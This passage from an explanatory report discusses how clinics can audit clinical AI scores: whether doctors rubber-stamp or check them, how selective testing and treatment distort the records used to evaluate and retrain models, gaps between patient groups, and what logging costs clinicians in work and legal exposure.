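Near-total agreement with the software may mean that doctors are deferring to it, or that it is usually right. Agreement can be high even when doctors pay no attention. Suppose the clinics use the 0.10 cut-off, and doctors toss a coin to decide on each of the 1,825 flagged patients and leave the other 8,175 alone. They would still agree with the software on about 91% of patients.

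*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. It covers 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists in a real hospital system, some of them from before the software arrived. Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings in the first year but only 12% by the second. They may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped checking it, and the agreement rate would be the same either way.

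How often radiologists hovered over the alerts is another clue to who decides. Those who hovered over about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of positive findings. Radiologists who hovered over 8% and those who hovered over 45% both agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the former bypassed the software while the latter examined its findings closely. An auditor could not distinguish these two groups by their agreement rate alone.

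Very short review times are another warning sign. A doctor who clears 40 flags in ten minutes can't have read 40 records, though a doctor who saw Mrs K. that morning may need only a few seconds for hers. To measure review time, the log has to record when the doctor opened the case and when she decided. The radiology study instead measured the time from ordering a scan to diagnosis. Its average of 3.6 hours would include any time the scan spent waiting. Few written reasons, or the same sentence pasted into every record, should also prompt a closer look, but busy doctors may think carefully and write nothing.

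A better test is to ask doctors for their judgement before they see the score. Suppose two of the clinics each refer 90 of 100 flagged patients. Without the score, doctors at the first clinic would have referred 88 of those 90, and doctors at the second would have referred 35. Final agreement is 90% at both, but the score changed many decisions only at the second. Those changes could be good or bad, depending on whether the score was right. To limit the extra work, the clinics could do this for a random sample of patients, hiding the score until the doctor has saved an answer.

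Shueh and colleagues planted errors to test DIASENTINEL's automatic checks, and the clinics could use planted errors in a similar way to test whether their doctors notice when the output is wrong. They could mix 20 old cases with wrong scores or altered summaries into a set of correct ones, and tell doctors beforehand that such exercises take place. If doctors catch 18 of the 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so a single exercise can't rank individual doctors. Doctors who suspect a test may also be more careful than usual.

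Disagreement doesn't prove good judgement either. *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examined 1,830 alerts about patients at high risk of dying. Hospital doctors disagreed with 15.7% of them. Classifying patients as high-risk only when doctors agreed with the alert predicted death within 30 days about as poorly as raising the alert threshold from 25% to 50% (AUC about 0.55–0.57 for both), but it identified more of the patients who died.

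Some useful responses don't fit "agree" or "disagree". Sivaraman and colleagues argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers should measure what clinicians are trying to achieve, such as a good follow-up plan. The log should therefore let Mrs K.'s doctor record that she doubted the score but asked the daughter to come in anyway.

### How a score distorts the data used to check it

Doctors test flagged patients more often, so they find more disease among them. Suppose they test 80% of the patients with flags and 5% of the others, and the tests are always right. With the 0.10 cut-off, the records a year later would contain the following:

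| | With a flag | Without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,825 | 8,175 |
| Patients with impairment | 400 | 100 |
| Diagnoses recorded | 320 | 5 |

These records would suggest that the software had flagged 320 of 325 cases, a sensitivity of 98%, when its real sensitivity is 80%. The 95 undiagnosed patients without flags would count as healthy, so if the vendor retrained the model on these records, the new version would give similar patients even lower risk scores. Doctors would then test fewer of them, and the next set of records would again make the model look more accurate than it is.

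*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) describes this problem as label selection, because the outcome, or label, is known only for some patients and the model affects which ones. The Bern data may contain an example. In the four hours after a BEACON alarm, 74% of patients had a lactate test, compared with 60% in similar periods without an alarm. BEACON's definition of circulatory failure includes a high lactate result, so extra tests could increase the number of recorded failures. Noori and colleagues caution that a patient's worsening condition may have prompted both the alarm and the test.

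Treatment also distorts the data by changing what happens to patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, so they no longer get treatment, although their tumours respond best to it. They die sooner, but the model's AUC stays high or even rises, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would mistake the harmful policy for a success.

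A model can also look worse because it helped. If doctors successfully treat the patients with the highest predicted risk, fewer of them have the predicted outcome. van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simplified yes/no treatment, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it cannot have been useful for deciding treatment, because outcomes haven't changed. This applies to predictions of future events that treatment can prevent, but not to Mrs K.'s score for current impairment, because a memory test doesn't change whether she is impaired.

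### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy for uneven testing is to test a random sample of patients without flags. If the clinics test 400 of the 8,175, each diagnosis represents about 20 cases in the whole group. They should expect to find about five cases, which would correctly put the total at about 100. By chance they could easily find as few as one or as many as ten, and estimate anything from 20 to 200. A larger sample would be more precise, but more people who are well would have unnecessary tests.

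The vendor could also retrain the model only on records from before launch or from a silent trial, when the score couldn't influence testing. But those records go out of date, and even then doctors were testing the patients they already worried about. Treating untested patients as "unknown" instead of healthy avoids false labels, but it leaves the model few unflagged patients to learn from.

A hospital can test whether a score improves patients' health by running a randomised trial like CONCERN's, but withholding the score becomes hard to defend once staff believe it saves lives. The falls protocol avoids withholding the score by comparing patients just above and just below the threshold. This design measures the effect only near the threshold, and its estimates can be very imprecise. With 11,758 patients, Scott and colleagues estimated that statins reduced deaths by 3.6 percentage points,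 with a confidence interval from a 10.1-point reduction to a 2.8-point increase.

### Differences between groups of patients

An overall audit can miss a serious problem in a small group. At Mount Sinai in New York, Noori and colleagues checked an Epic model that predicts missed appointments. For evening appointments, it predicted that 31.7% of patients would not come, but 58.5% did not come. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the model's predictions, so they barely affected the average.

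In Bern, BEACON's AUC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. For respiratory failure, it was 0.97 in patients under 50 and 0.82 in those aged 65 and over. The gap between the sexes briefly became large enough to trigger a warning, but the researchers think this probably reflected the small number of patients in each 18-day period. Only 64 of the 212 patients were women. Auditors should set a minimum group size and look for gaps that last.

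The clinics should compare patient groups at every stage, because American rules on discrimination cover the use of a tool as well as its purchase. An LLM might miss more facts in notes written through an interpreter, or doctors might dismiss more flags for patients who live alone. Uneven testing can also hide unfairness. If doctors rarely test patients from one group unless the software flags them, it will seem to miss almost nobody in that group.

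In the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, some radiologists rejected half of the software's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. This variation persisted after years of use. A patient's diagnosis may therefore depend partly on who reads the scan, even if the software treats every patient alike.

### How often clinicians document their response

Good figures on how often clinicians record what they did with an AI output are hard to find. In the Vietnamese tetanus study, clinicians commented on the patient's state or the model's performance for 1,105 of 3,406 alerts (32%). The alerts went to a study clinician who was not treating the patients, and at some hours nobody was available to respond. Ordinary staff might comment less often because reviewing alerts isn't their main job, or more often because they know the patient.

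Saleska and colleagues counted only the alerts that doctors answered, so their figures don't show how many alerts doctors ignored. Where doctors agreed with an alert, discussions of the patient's wishes, referrals to palliative care and changes to resuscitation status were much more common. A one-click answer therefore gives some information, but it doesn't prove that anyone acted, as the missing assessments in the Vanderbilt trial showed.

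### Extra work and legal exposure

Logging adds work for clinicians, but the software can fill in most fields, including versions, scores, thresholds and opening times. If a doctor spends 30 seconds recording a reason for each of the 1,825 patients with flags, that adds about 15 hours to the 152 hours of checking. The records also take up storage: 212 patients in Bern generated 223,840 records in under four months. Noori and colleagues suggest saving full detail after major updates and only a sample of it at other times. The clinics should still keep a basic entry for every patient, because a missed patient may otherwise have no record to trace.

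The legal objection to keeping a log is harder to answer. A log that shows a doctor opened a 22% score and closed it four seconds later could help a patient who sues her. Noori and colleagues recommend keeping the log separate from the legal medical record and storing references to patient data instead of copies. That protects privacy, but a court could still order the clinics to hand over the log. References also fail if someone later edits the original note, so the database has to keep old versions.

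The same log could protect the doctor. If she never received Mrs K.'s score, or the summary she read left out the daughter's remark, the log is the best evidence of that.

Doctors may also write defensively, in standard phrases, if they expect managers to judge every entry, and a log full of those phrases would be useless for finding errors. The clinics could agree with their doctors that routine audits will use grouped data, and that managers will open an individual doctor's entries only to investigate possible harm to a patient. They would have to tell the doctors that this agreement doesn't bind a court.
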